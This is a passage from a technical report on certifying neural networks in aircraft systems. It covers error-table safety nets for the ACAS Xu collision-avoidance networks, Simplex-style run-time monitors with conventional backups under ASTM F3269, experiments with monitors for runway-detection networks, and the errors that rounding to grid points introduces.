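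The claim in the part on robustness is that the developers have identified and mitigated the situations in which the network gives wrong advisories. The box-by-box check identifies them, and the switch to the stored extract mitigates them. A defeater in another part is that agreement with the standard's data may not be enough. The paper addresses this by comparing how the network-based system and the original tables behave in simulated encounters. It presents the approach as covering two of EASA's building blocks, learning assurance and safety risk mitigation, so it treats the safety net as both a mitigation and a source of evidence about the network.

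*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022) then connected the argument with a standard. EUROCAE and SAE, which write many of the technical standards for aircraft equipment, have a joint working group on machine learning. Its planned standard, AS6983, should do for learned functions roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The paper gives reusable argument patterns for the draft standard and applies them to ACAS Xu. Each pattern sets out the steps from an objective to the kind of evidence that would support it, and a developer supplies the evidence from a particular project.

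According to Christensen and colleagues, the argument depends on the table being the formal specification, with each entry serving as a small requirement. If the combined system agrees with the table everywhere, the comparison has tested every requirement, and the safety net has captured and corrected each remaining disagreement. Nobody can trace a requirement to a network's weights, but under this approach the reviewer needs to know only that the system's output matches each entry.

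The 2022 paper bases its argument on AS6983, a standard that was still a draft when the paper appeared. Gabreau and colleagues say that they freely interpreted work in progress and that parts of the argument may have to change. Four years later, Christensen and colleagues still describe the standard as forthcoming. The paper is therefore a proposal for how an applicant could argue the case, and it does not establish that an authority would accept the argument.

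ACAS Xu is also a favourable example. In slides for a certification workgroup, Pagetti (2022) called it the "simplest situation", since the network replaces a function whose correct outputs are already known. A developer whose network finds runways in camera images has no complete list of correct answers to check the network's outputs against.

### DLR's common format

The French papers described the architecture but came without a released implementation. DLR began to supply the missing tools in 2024. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues presented a general data format for error tables and recommended algorithms for filling them and organising them for quick access. They also built the Advisory Viewer, a program that draws a network's advisories as a map. An engineer can choose two variables to plot, such as the forward and sideways distance to the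 other aircraft, and see the map change immediately when adjusting a third.

The map and the error table have different uses. Someone looking at the map may notice a patch of "strong left" in the middle of an area of "strong right" and ask what went wrong in training. But a map shows only two variables at a time, and no inspector could look at every combination of the others. The sweep checks every listed state but doesn't explain the errors. The 2024 paper describes the result as a framework for "100 % assurance of small neural networks", but that assurance covers only the listed states.

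The format includes a manifest, a file that lists the permitted inputs and assigns each of them to a network and an error table. For VCAS, for example, one entry says that a particular network and table apply when the previous advisory has index 1. DLR published 17 rules for checking a complete set of files. Several of them support the assumptions behind the proof:

- Every permitted input must belong to at least one network or table, so that the system always has an answer.
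- No permitted input may belong to more than one network and table, so that two parts of the system cannot give conflicting advisories.
- The error table must be able to determine, for any valid input, whether it has the answer or the system must run the network.
- The networks and tables must use the same grid spacing as the manifest.

A mistake in these files could undo the benefit of a perfect sweep. If someone paired a network with another network's error table, the system would apply corrections where the network was already right and leave its real errors in place. The standard checking tool for this type of file examines one file at a time, so it cannot detect this mismatch. DLR therefore says users need a separate validator to check the files against one another.

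### Training the 49 networks

The 2024 paper did not establish what kind of network makes the combined system smallest. In their 2026 paper, Christensen and colleagues studied this question on HCAS and VCAS, using a separate network for each of the 40 HCAS grids and nine VCAS grids.

The authors varied four features of the networks:

| Feature | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 5 |
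| Units per layer | 25, 50, 100, 150, 200 | About 50 to 100 |
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU | ReLU |
| Training target | All scores, or only the best advisory | Only the best advisory |

These options give 120 combinations, and each network was trained five times per combination to reduce the influence of chance. The measure of success was the percentage of states that ended up in the error table. Layers wider than about 100 units improved the median result only slightly, and their results varied much more between training runs.

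The activation function turns each unit's weighted inputs into an output. ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. LeakyReLU keeps a small fraction of each negative value, and GELU replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve. Earlier research on other tasks had favoured LeakyReLU over ReLU, but ReLU did better here. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this is because the table's advisories change at sharp boundaries, though they did not test this explanation separately.

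The choice of training target made a large difference. The older approach trains a network to reproduce the score, or Q-value, of every advisory. In the HCAS example with invented scores, the targets would be −4, −6, −1, −7 and −2, and the third advisory, "weak right", is correct because it has the highest score. Suppose the network estimates −1.6 for "weak right" and −1.5 for "strong right". Both estimates are off by only about half a point, yet the system picks the wrong advisory. An error of five points in the score for "strong left" might not change which advisory the system picks, but training would penalize it much more.

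The alternative is one-hot encoding, in which the correct advisory has the target 1 and all the others have 0. The same example becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Training then concentrates on which advisory is best, and the error table depends only on that. One-hot encoding reduced the median share of stored states at least tenfold, particularly for the smaller networks. It discards the scores, but this makes no difference at the grid points.

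Damour and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021, when networks that learned the costs did better than networks that learned only the decision. Christensen and colleagues point out that the earlier team tested decision-only learning on just one network, a wide one designed for learning costs. Both results may therefore be right for the networks concerned, but neither shows that one target is better in general.

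The final systems use ReLU, one-hot encoding and 100 units per layer, with three hidden layers for HCAS and five for VCAS. Each network is the best of its five trained versions. The score used to choose it is an exact count of the network's errors over all the states it will ever receive, so picking the best score does not make the result look better than it is, as it would in most machine-learning studies. Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS on a workstation with a powerful graphics card.

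| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Mean time per advisory (CPU) | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

The percentages correspond to roughly 7,500 stored states for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Both systems would fit into the 512 MB of a current flight management computer, although the error tables make up more than 99% of the VCAS total. The tables are this large partly because the entries are stored in a k-d tree, which arranges points so that a search can rule out large groups of them at each step. An average VCAS entry takes up about 280 bytes in this form. A plain binary format would need 17, and the paper estimates that it would reduce the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

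In the sweep of network designs, the median share of stored states was one to two orders of magnitude lower for VCAS than for HCAS. The paper attributes this partly to the angles in HCAS, because bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction but enter the network as numbers at opposite ends of a scale. Yet in the final systems VCAS has the larger share of errors, 2.23% against 0.35%, and the paper does not explain this reversal. The most likely reason is that the final figures are averages, and one or two difficult VCAS networks can raise an average without affecting the median. The paper does mention that the VCAS networks vary more in the complexity of what they have to learn. If a few networks cause most of the errors, giving those networks their own design could save a lot of memory.

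ACAS X updates its advisory about once per second, so a response within 50 microseconds leaves a very wide margin. The measured times come from a fast desktop processor, and a certified flight computer would be slower. But even if it were 1,000 times slower, VCAS would respond in about 46 milliseconds.

The speed also makes the sweep easy to repeat. At 46.4 microseconds per state, the desktop processor would sweep all 36.5 million VCAS states in about 28 minutes. A flight computer 100 times slower would need about two days, which is still practical as a final check on the hardware. The French team needed about as long to check 304,000 boxes, although their method also covered the space between the table's entries.

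Christensen and colleagues released the trained networks, error tables, manifests and training code, so another team can repeat the sweep and confirm the counts without trusting the original training process. The released systems are still simplified models. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and they warn that the sizes they report do not predict those of a certified product.

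### Why a poor network costs memory and not safety

The 2026 paper claims that even its worst network would remain certifiable. A less accurate model ordinarily makes more mistakes in service, but a table-based safety net stores the model's mistakes at the grid points in an error table so that they can be corrected.

If a program that always outputs "clear" replaces the network in the ten-state grid, it is wrong in the six states where the reference table specifies a turn, so the error table grows from three entries to six. The combined system still gives the right advisory in all ten states. The proof does not depend on how often the network is right, so it applies to this useless program as much as to a good network.

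What changes is the size of the system:

total memory = network + (number of errors × memory per entry)

At the sizes reported for the k-d tree, each percentage point of errors adds about 4.4 MiB for HCAS and 99 MiB for VCAS. A VCAS network wrong in more than about 5% of states would therefore not fit into 512 MB, even with no other software in memory. Accuracy still matters to a developer because it affects whether the system fits the hardware. The paper accordingly describes its search for the best network as a way to make deployment cheaper. According to the paper, every design tested does equally well at satisfying the eleven EASA objectives that the paper claims to address.

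The claim depends on the system rounding every in-flight measurement to a listed state, so that the network never receives an input that the sweep did not check. If the system passed the measured values directly to the network, as the French design does, a badly trained network could be correct at every corner of a grid box and wrong in the middle. Rounding removes that danger, but the advisory for the nearest listed state may not suit the actual encounter.

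If the claim holds, storing corrections also makes it easier to change the reference table. Suppose the standards bodies revise 1,000 entries in the VCAS tables. The developer could keep the existing networks, repeat the sweep and generate new error tables. These would have at most 1,000 more entries than the old ones, adding less than 0.3 MiB. The developer would need to retrain the networks only if the error tables became too large for the aircraft's memory.

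## The case for a run-time monitor with a conventional backup

DLR's error table requires a complete list of correct answers, which does not exist for most learned functions, including those that interpret camera images. Instead of that list, a monitored safety net needs a way to recognise a dangerous situation and a simpler function that can get the aircraft out of it.

The case for a run-time monitor with a conventional backup depends on it being easier to protect against a network's errors than to replace the network. For example, an aircraft might steer itself along a taxiway using a network that interprets camera images. A conventional program that replaced the network would have to recognise faded markings, wet concrete and other aircraft, whereas one that protected against its errors may only have to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser and brake in time.

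### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers know this arrangement as the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". It has five parts:

- The plant is whatever the system controls, in this case the aircraft.
- The advanced controller does the full job well, but nobody has proved it safe. Here it is the learned function.
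- The backup controller does a simpler job that engineers can verify, such as braking to a stop.
- The monitor watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit.
- The switch connects one of the two controllers to the plant.

Because engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance, the plant stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the advanced controller can also be a human pilot, with the backup taking over when the pilot is about to break a limit.

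Simplex does not establish the quality of the learned function. In its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety.

### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into requirements for aircraft in 2017 and revised them in 2021. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation development processes. This includes learned functions, car components with a long service record, and software whose source code is unavailable. ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft and says that it may also suit aspects of crewed ones.

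F3269 keeps the monitor, switch and backup (which it calls the recovery function) and adds an input manager, which checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor or backup uses them. For example, if a receiver reports that a taxiing aircraft has moved 80 metres in a tenth of a second, the input manager can compare this with a model of how aircraft move and reject it. Without this check, bad data could make the monitor give a wrong result even if its software worked correctly.

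The monitor and backup need the development assurance level that the safety assessment assigns to the function they protect. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a level A function needs a level A monitor, switch and backup. The backup may perform less well than the learned function, but it must be safe everywhere the learned function operates. Designers check that each operating point, for example across all speeds and sensor ranges, has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must develop one or prohibit operation at that point.

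ASTM allows developers to use run-time assurance instead of assurance during design or together with it. EASA is stricter, since its concept paper allows mitigation only for gaps that remain in learning assurance and explainability. A developer who paired an untested network with an excellent monitor could follow ASTM F3269 and still have most of EASA's objectives left to meet. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is closer to EASA's position, because it treats Simplex as a practical complement to testing and verification where complete verification is infeasible.

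ASTM claims that this design lets developers improve the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. The claim is plausible for a monitor that measures the distance to an obstacle, because retraining the network does not change the distance the aircraft needs to stop. It is less plausible for a monitor that compares images with the network's training data, because new training data would require a new monitor.

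### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch to the backup while the aircraft is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it out of danger. Switching does not help if the aircraft is already too close to an obstacle to stop. At each check, the monitor must establish that the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state when the backup takes effect, whatever the learned function does in the meantime. If it cannot establish this, it must switch immediately.

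For a taxiing aircraft whose backup is to brake in a straight line, the condition reduces to a stopping distance:

distance needed = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. Suppose the aircraft moves at 10 m/s, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. It travels 5 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. If the measured distance to the obstacle can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor has to switch to the backup before the reading falls below 33 metres. The half-second must cover every delay, from the interval between two checks to the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

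The required distance changes quickly with speed and surface:

| Speed | Deceleration | Travelled during 0.5 s delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots (5.1 m/s) | 2 m/s² | 2.6 m | 6.6 m | 9 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 5 m | 25 m | 30 m |
| 10 m/s, slippery surface | 1 m/s² | 5 m | 50 m | 55 m |
| 30 knots (15.4 m/s) | 2 m/s² | 7.7 m | 59.5 m | 67 m |

A fixed threshold of 33 metres would fail in the last two rows, so the monitor needs the speed as an input and must be designed with a cautious assumption about the surface. The formula also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the learned controller opened the throttles and accelerated at 1 m/s² for that half-second, the aircraft would need almost 33 metres before allowing for measurement error.

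Sometimes no threshold is early enough. If fog reduces the obstacle sensor's range to 20 metres, an aircraft flying at 10 m/s cannot stop before reaching an obstacle that has just come into view. Subtracting 3 metres for measurement error leaves 17 metres, which is enough to stop only from about 7.3 m/s. To cover this gap in F3269's point-by-point check, the designers would have to set an operating limit that either caps the speed or prohibits using the system in such fog.

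F3269 distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. In the taxiing example, the limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is the reading of 33 metres. Under the standard, crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the learned function caused the problem.

An aircraft approaching to land cannot stop, so the usual escape is to climb away. Suppose it is descending at 3.5 m/s, the climb takes two seconds to begin, and the aircraft can then reduce its descent rate by 1 m/s every second. It loses 7 metres during the delay and about 6 more before it stops descending. The monitor therefore has to act at least 13 metres above the ground, plus an allowance for error in the measured height.

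Designers must also decide whether the learned function may take over again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the original Simplex design the backup stays in control permanently. It presents a version that can switch back to the neural controller and retrain it during operation. F3269 also permits a return once the function's behaviour has become acceptable, but does not require retraining. If the taxiing aircraft returned control to the learned function as soon as the reading rose back to 33 metres, it might repeatedly brake and accelerate. Setting a higher threshold for the return, such as 50 metres, would prevent this.

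### What monitors can check

The simplest monitors check the inputs of the learned function. A range check compares measured quantities, such as the aircraft's position or the brightness of the image, with the limits of the operational design domain. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It detects when the function is used outside the conditions it was designed for, but misses every error that occurs within the limits.

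An out-of-distribution check also looks at inputs, but compares them statistically with the training data. It can respond to a fault that nobody listed in advance, such as dirt on the lens. However, a network can fail on an ordinary-looking image and succeed on a strange one. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, also notes that simple out-of-distribution methods often give overlapping scores for normal and abnormal inputs. When the scores overlap, any threshold will cause the monitor to miss some abnormal inputs or reject some normal ones.

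Output monitors check the network's result for plausibility. They can reject a runway position that jumps 40 metres sideways between two consecutive images, because no aircraft moves sideways that fast, but they cannot detect a wrong position that stays constant or drifts at a believable rate. Detecting those errors requires comparison with an independent sensor, such as the satellite receiver in the runway-centreline example, and even then the monitor misses small errors. Some networks also output an uncertainty estimate, which is useful for inputs like those in training but can be too low for unfamiliar ones.

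A third approach is to monitor the state of the aircraft, such as its speed, altitude or distance from the taxiway edge. A state monitor can detect a dangerous situation whatever its cause, even one nobody foresaw. But it reacts only once the error has begun to move the aircraft, so it depends most heavily on having enough room to recover. It also needs a reliable measurement of the state. If the only estimate of the aircraft's position comes from the camera network and is wrong, the monitor can fail to detect that the aircraft is leaving the taxiway. And if the learned function only advises a pilot, a state monitor cannot distinguish an unusual manoeuvre caused by bad advice from one the pilot chose independently.

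### Two cases from EASA's concept paper

EASA tried out its objectives on a visual landing system made by the Swiss company Daedalean. The two had already studied the system in a joint project called "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN). It guides pilots of light aircraft to hard-surface runways in clear daylight. It uses images from one forward-looking camera to calculate the aircraft's position and its deviation from the glide path, and shows both on a cockpit display.

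In Issue 02, EASA lists six monitoring functions for this system. They monitor the sensors, the characteristics of the image and the system's internal health, test the components at power-up, enable or disable the output, and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing. All except the sensor monitoring run on the main processing unit, which EASA lists separately from the neural-network processing. The system disables its outputs if an image looks unlike the training data or the estimated uncertainty is high.

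The pilot, who is flying in good visibility and needs the system only for additional information, then continues by eye or goes around. No conventional guidance system takes over automatically. This fits F3269, which allows a human to act as the recovery function. Relying on the pilot would not suit a version that steered through the autopilot, because the pilot would have to notice the loss of guidance and take the controls, possibly close to the ground. The use case mentions that version but does not pursue it, noting that it would bring more severe failure conditions and a higher AI level.

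The case also describes comparing the output with satellite navigation and the radio-based instrument landing system, where available. These comparisons help to select data for the continuous safety assessment but are not used to switch the output off in flight. A developer could also use them to monitor the output in flight, but the system would then depend on equipment that many small airfields lack.

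Despite all this monitoring, the system needs no safety risk mitigation under SRM-01, according to the case, because the developer can fully cover all the other objectives. The automatic shutdown counts towards an explainability objective that requires warning the user about unsafe operating conditions. The SRM-01 conclusion is more an expectation for a finished product than a result, since in the case's own account the project did not explicitly capture complete requirements and the flight tests ran on uncertified hardware.

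Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system has much more authority. It receives a clearance from ground control by radio, reads it back, plans a route and, once the crew approves the route, controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel. A lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or steers around them. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center.

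EASA's account describes no separate automatic monitor for this system. The crew member who would normally taxi the aircraft watches the system instead and can override or disconnect it at any time. The pilot is both monitor and backup, so the switching condition has to allow for human reaction time. If a pilot needs 2 seconds to notice a problem and brake, an aircraft at 10 m/s travels 20 metres before it begins to slow and 45 metres in total before it stops, 50% more than with the automatic monitor. At 30 knots, the usual maximum taxi speed, the total is about 90 metres. A pilot can recognise many problems that a lidar cannot, such as a turn onto the wrong taxiway, but an automatic monitor would be better at braking for an obstacle that appears nearby.

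The system sends the readback to ground control without separate approval, so the crew cannot override it beforehand and can only correct it afterwards. The case is also incomplete, since EASA wrote it while the project with Boeing was still under way.

### Experiments with runway images

Two recent experiments tested monitors on the kind of function that the CoDANN system performs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a small network to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, drew the box in the wrong place or fitted the box too loosely. By this fairly strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

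The team added three monitors in sequence. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits of a normal approach. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of visible edges, with the training images. The third examined values inside the network and compared them with those from correct detections. The following rates come from converting the published figures into shares of the wrong and correct images:

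| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. This was almost as many as the sum of their individual results, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors therefore complement each other. The monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that share at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Most of the improvement over chance came from the monitor inside the network. With all three in use, the network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images that passed.

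This comparison is a little unfair to the position check, which is meant to exclude approaches outside the design limits even when the network succeeds on them. The test set contained many such approaches, so the check would trigger less often on a normal approach. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that, with their monitors, the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

They also damaged the test images with noise, fog, blur and changes in brightness. The image-property check rejected every image with strong noise, which was sensible because the network was wrong on 82% of them. It also rejected almost every image with light noise, although the network was right on 68%. Moderate frosted-glass blur was more dangerous because the network's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, but the check caught only 16% of the errors.

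The monitor inside the network did worst in strong noise, catching only 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct images. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the network's detections, and the network detects nothing when noise hides the runway completely.

An output monitor can use knowledge that the other monitors lack. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a network marks the four corners of the runway and estimates how uncertain each mark is. The runway's true dimensions are known, so the monitor can test whether the marks fit together:

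1. It calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four marks.
2. It works out where the corners would appear in the image from that position.
3. It measures the differences between those points and the network's marks, and divides them by the estimated uncertainties.
4. It adds the squares of the results, with a correction for the fitting, and rejects the output if the sum is too large.

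The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find a faulty satellite signal. It works when there are more measurements than unknowns. Here, four corners supply eight coordinates and position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two measurements for checking. If the network's errors follow the normal distribution it predicts, the chance that a good output exceeds a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/2). A threshold of 9.2 then gives false alarms on 1% of good images.

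Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position in the network's output. The sums for these outputs were clearly separate from those for normal outputs. Valentin and colleagues did not publish a detection or false-alarm rate, and they tested only this large error, so the result does not show how well the monitor would detect an error of 20 metres.

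The false-alarm rate also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its uncertainty estimates by about 20%. Without this correction, the nominal false-alarm rate of 1% would rise to about 4%. At 30 images per second, even a 1% rate would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. A practical system would have to wait for several rejections in a row, which adds to the delay in the switching condition.

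The geometric test misses errors in which all four corners are wrong in a way that matches another possible aircraft position. This could happen if the network marked a parallel runway with the same dimensions. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect such perfectly correlated errors, so a developer would need a satellite position or another independent measurement to catch them.

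### Whether the monitor is easier to build than the function

A critic could object that these experiments only move the problem to the monitor. Developers use machine learning for vision because nobody can write rules for what a runway looks like, and a monitor that recognises wrong answers seems to need the same rules. Dario and colleagues themselves note that conventional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the system's state and define the hazards, but that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Rules about the values inside a network do not help much either, because those values have no clear meaning for the aircraft's safety.

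Checking whether a situation is safe can be much easier than performing the task. The auto-taxi system must interpret a spoken clearance, navigate the airport and react to other traffic. A monitor that prevents collisions needs only a distance, a speed and the stopping formula. It will allow an inefficient route, or even the wrong taxiway, as long as the aircraft can stop. The geometric test for runway corners is similar, because checking that four points fit a known rectangle takes much less knowledge than finding them in an image.

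The backup may be easier to provide as well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the usual advance proof that the backup is safe. The system accepts a new command only if it can calculate a safe continuation from the resulting state. Otherwise, it follows the last continuation it found to be safe. This method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

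This reply is strongest for control functions, where conventional sensors can measure the danger. The F-16 method needs the aircraft's positions and predicted movements, and the taxiing monitor needs a reliable distance measurement. The reply is weaker for perception, because the learned function often supplies a measurement that conventional sensors don't. A monitor can check a detected runway against a surveyed map, but the map can't show whether a person has just walked onto the runway. To catch that, the developer needs a second sensor that can detect people, or a pilot who can see the runway.

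## Whether agreement at grid points holds in flight

The proof behind a table-based safety net covers the states listed in the reference table, and an aircraft in flight is almost never exactly in one of them. The HCAS table, for example, lists distances of 5,000 and 7,000 feet with nothing in between. If the other aircraft is 6,200 feet away, the system needs a rule for choosing an advisory, and the quality of that advisory depends on both the rule and the table.

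### Three ways to treat the states in between

DLR's system uses the nearest listed state. Another option is to interpolate, which means averaging the scores of the surrounding entries, with more weight on the closer ones, and picking the advisory with the highest average. The two rules can disagree. Suppose the other aircraft is 4° to the left of straight ahead, the nearest listed bearings are 0° and 9°, and the table holds these invented scores:

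| Advisory | Score at 0° | Score at 9° | Interpolated at 4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak right | −1 | −6 | −3.2 |
| Strong right | −2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Rounding to 0° gives "weak right", while interpolation gives "strong right". With these scores, interpolation switches to the stronger turn at about 1.6° and rounding switches at 4.5°, so the two rules give different advice between those bearings.

Interpolation is not always safer than rounding. Suppose "strong left" scores 0 at one listed state and −10 at the next, "strong right" scores the reverse, and "clear of conflict" scores −4 at both. Halfway between them, each turn averages −5, so interpolation selects "clear of conflict" even though a turn is best at both listed states. Rounding to either state would select a turn.

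Christensen and colleagues say the original tables were interpolated and call their own rounding a deliberate departure. But Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wrote in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the early ACAS Xu system used the nearest table entry, and Christensen and colleagues cite that paper on this point. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) described the system the same way in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. DLR's rule therefore seems to be the original one, at least for those early tables.

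DLR's design departs more clearly from ACAS Xu in how it treats sensor error. As Julian and colleagues explain, ACAS Xu turns an uncertain measurement into several possible states, each with a weight. It adds up the weighted scores for each advisory and picks the highest total. In the example, if states that round to 0° have 60% of the weight and states that round to 9° have 40%, "weak right" totals −3.0 and "strong right" −1.8, so the system advises the stronger turn. DLR's final networks cannot make this calculation, because one-hot training discards the scores and the error tables store only an advisory. A weighted vote among advisories would choose "weak right" instead. ACAS Xu also uses the scores to combine advice about several aircraft, so a product based on DLR's design would need another method for that too.

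The French design of Damour and colleagues needs no rounding, because its proof covers whole boxes of the grid. Such a proof may still not rule out every wrong advisory. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* reported in 2018 on 177 regions proven for ACAS Xu networks. The proofs excluded every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

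The French proof accepts any advisory found at a corner of the box. DLR's rounding always meets that condition, because the nearest listed state is one of the corners. The proof therefore establishes that a network can work safely without rounding, where "safely" means staying within the table's advice, but it sets no stricter test of which advisory is right. Where the corners of a box hold opposite turns, both designs can issue either one.

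Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their 100% guarantee applies only to the discretised operational design domain and that rounding determines what happens between grid points. They leave extending the guarantee to whole intervals for future work. An extension like the French one would let them drop the rounding, but it would not establish that the resulting advisories keep two aircraft apart.

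### How far rounding moves the other aircraft

The published HCAS grid has bearings every 9°, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5°. The sideways shift grows with distance, and the gaps between the listed distances also widen:

| Distance to the other aircraft | Sideways shift at 4.5° | Largest rounding of distance nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 80 ft | 250 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 390 ft | 1,000 ft |
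| 20,000 ft | 1,600 ft | 1,000 ft |
| 40,000 ft | 3,100 ft | 4,000 ft |

Researchers in this field define a near mid-air collision as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Beyond about 6,400 feet, rounding the bearing alone can shift the other aircraft's calculated position sideways by more than 500 feet. The relative headings in the table are also 9° apart, so rounding can change the heading by up to 4.5°. An aircraft flying at 200 feet per second covers 12,000 feet in a minute, and a 4.5° heading error puts it about 940 feet from the position calculated with the rounded heading.

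Rounding time adds another error. HCAS has networks for 40 and 60 seconds and none in between, so rounding to the nearest one can be off by up to 10 seconds. If the true time is 51 seconds, the system uses the 60-second network and acts as though it had nine more seconds than it does. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, rounded time down instead. Their rule turns 59 seconds into 40, which is a larger error, but it never overestimates the time available.

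The VCAS grid is finer, with altitudes every 25 feet when the aircraft are nearly level with each other and times every second. The spacing of its vertical rates matters more. Near level flight, the rates are 3 feet per second apart, so each aircraft's rate can be off by up to 1.5 feet per second. Over 40 seconds, the two aircraft's errors can add up to 120 feet, which is more than the 100 feet of vertical separation the system is meant to maintain. At climb or descent rates above 50 feet per second, the spacing is 10 feet per second, and the same calculation gives 400 feet.

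These figures are worst cases, and the errors do not accumulate because the system takes a new measurement every second. In HCAS, the sideways error also shrinks as the aircraft approach each other. Two aircraft flying head-on at 200 feet per second each take 100 seconds to close 40,000 feet, which leaves plenty of time to correct a poor early advisory. From 5,000 feet apart, they have only 12.5 seconds. The system must correct itself early enough in every encounter, and a calculation on a single state cannot show whether it does.

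### Advisories that alternate

Sensor noise creates a further problem near the midpoint between two listed states. Suppose the true bearing is 4.5° and the sensor is usually wrong by up to 1°. About half the measurements round to 0° and half to 9°, so the advisory may change every second. A pilot can tolerate switching between a weak and a strong right turn, but if the two entries are "strong left" and "strong right", the turns largely cancel and the aircraft continues roughly straight ahead.

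Any system that chooses from a short list of advisories, including one that interpolates, has such boundaries. The tables reduce the problem by taking the previous advisory into account and penalising reversals. But when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the distance in HCAS, many small regions of the state space could produce both "strong left" and "strong right", whatever the previous advisory had been. They could no longer rule out a sequence of reversals that ended in a near collision.

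The same thing happened in VCAS under the assumption that a pilot might take three seconds to respond. If the other aircraft was slightly above, the system advised a descent. But a pilot still following an older advisory might climb past that aircraft, and the system would then reverse to a climb. Adding a rule against a second reversal eliminated the near collisions in the analysis.

Such a rule complicates the case for a table-based safety net. A filter placed after the safety net would sometimes give the pilot the previous advisory instead of the one the table specifies. The developer would have to either include the filter in the specification or penalise reversals more heavily when computing the table, and then repeat the sweep.

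### Following whole encounters

A closed-loop analysis follows a whole encounter as the system issues an advisory, the aircraft move, and the system responds to their new positions. Julian and Kochenderfer did this with reachability analysis. They divided the state space into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give in each. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, they calculated all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until a near collision appeared or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The calculation slightly overestimates what can happen, so a safe result is a proof, but an unsafe one may be a false alarm.

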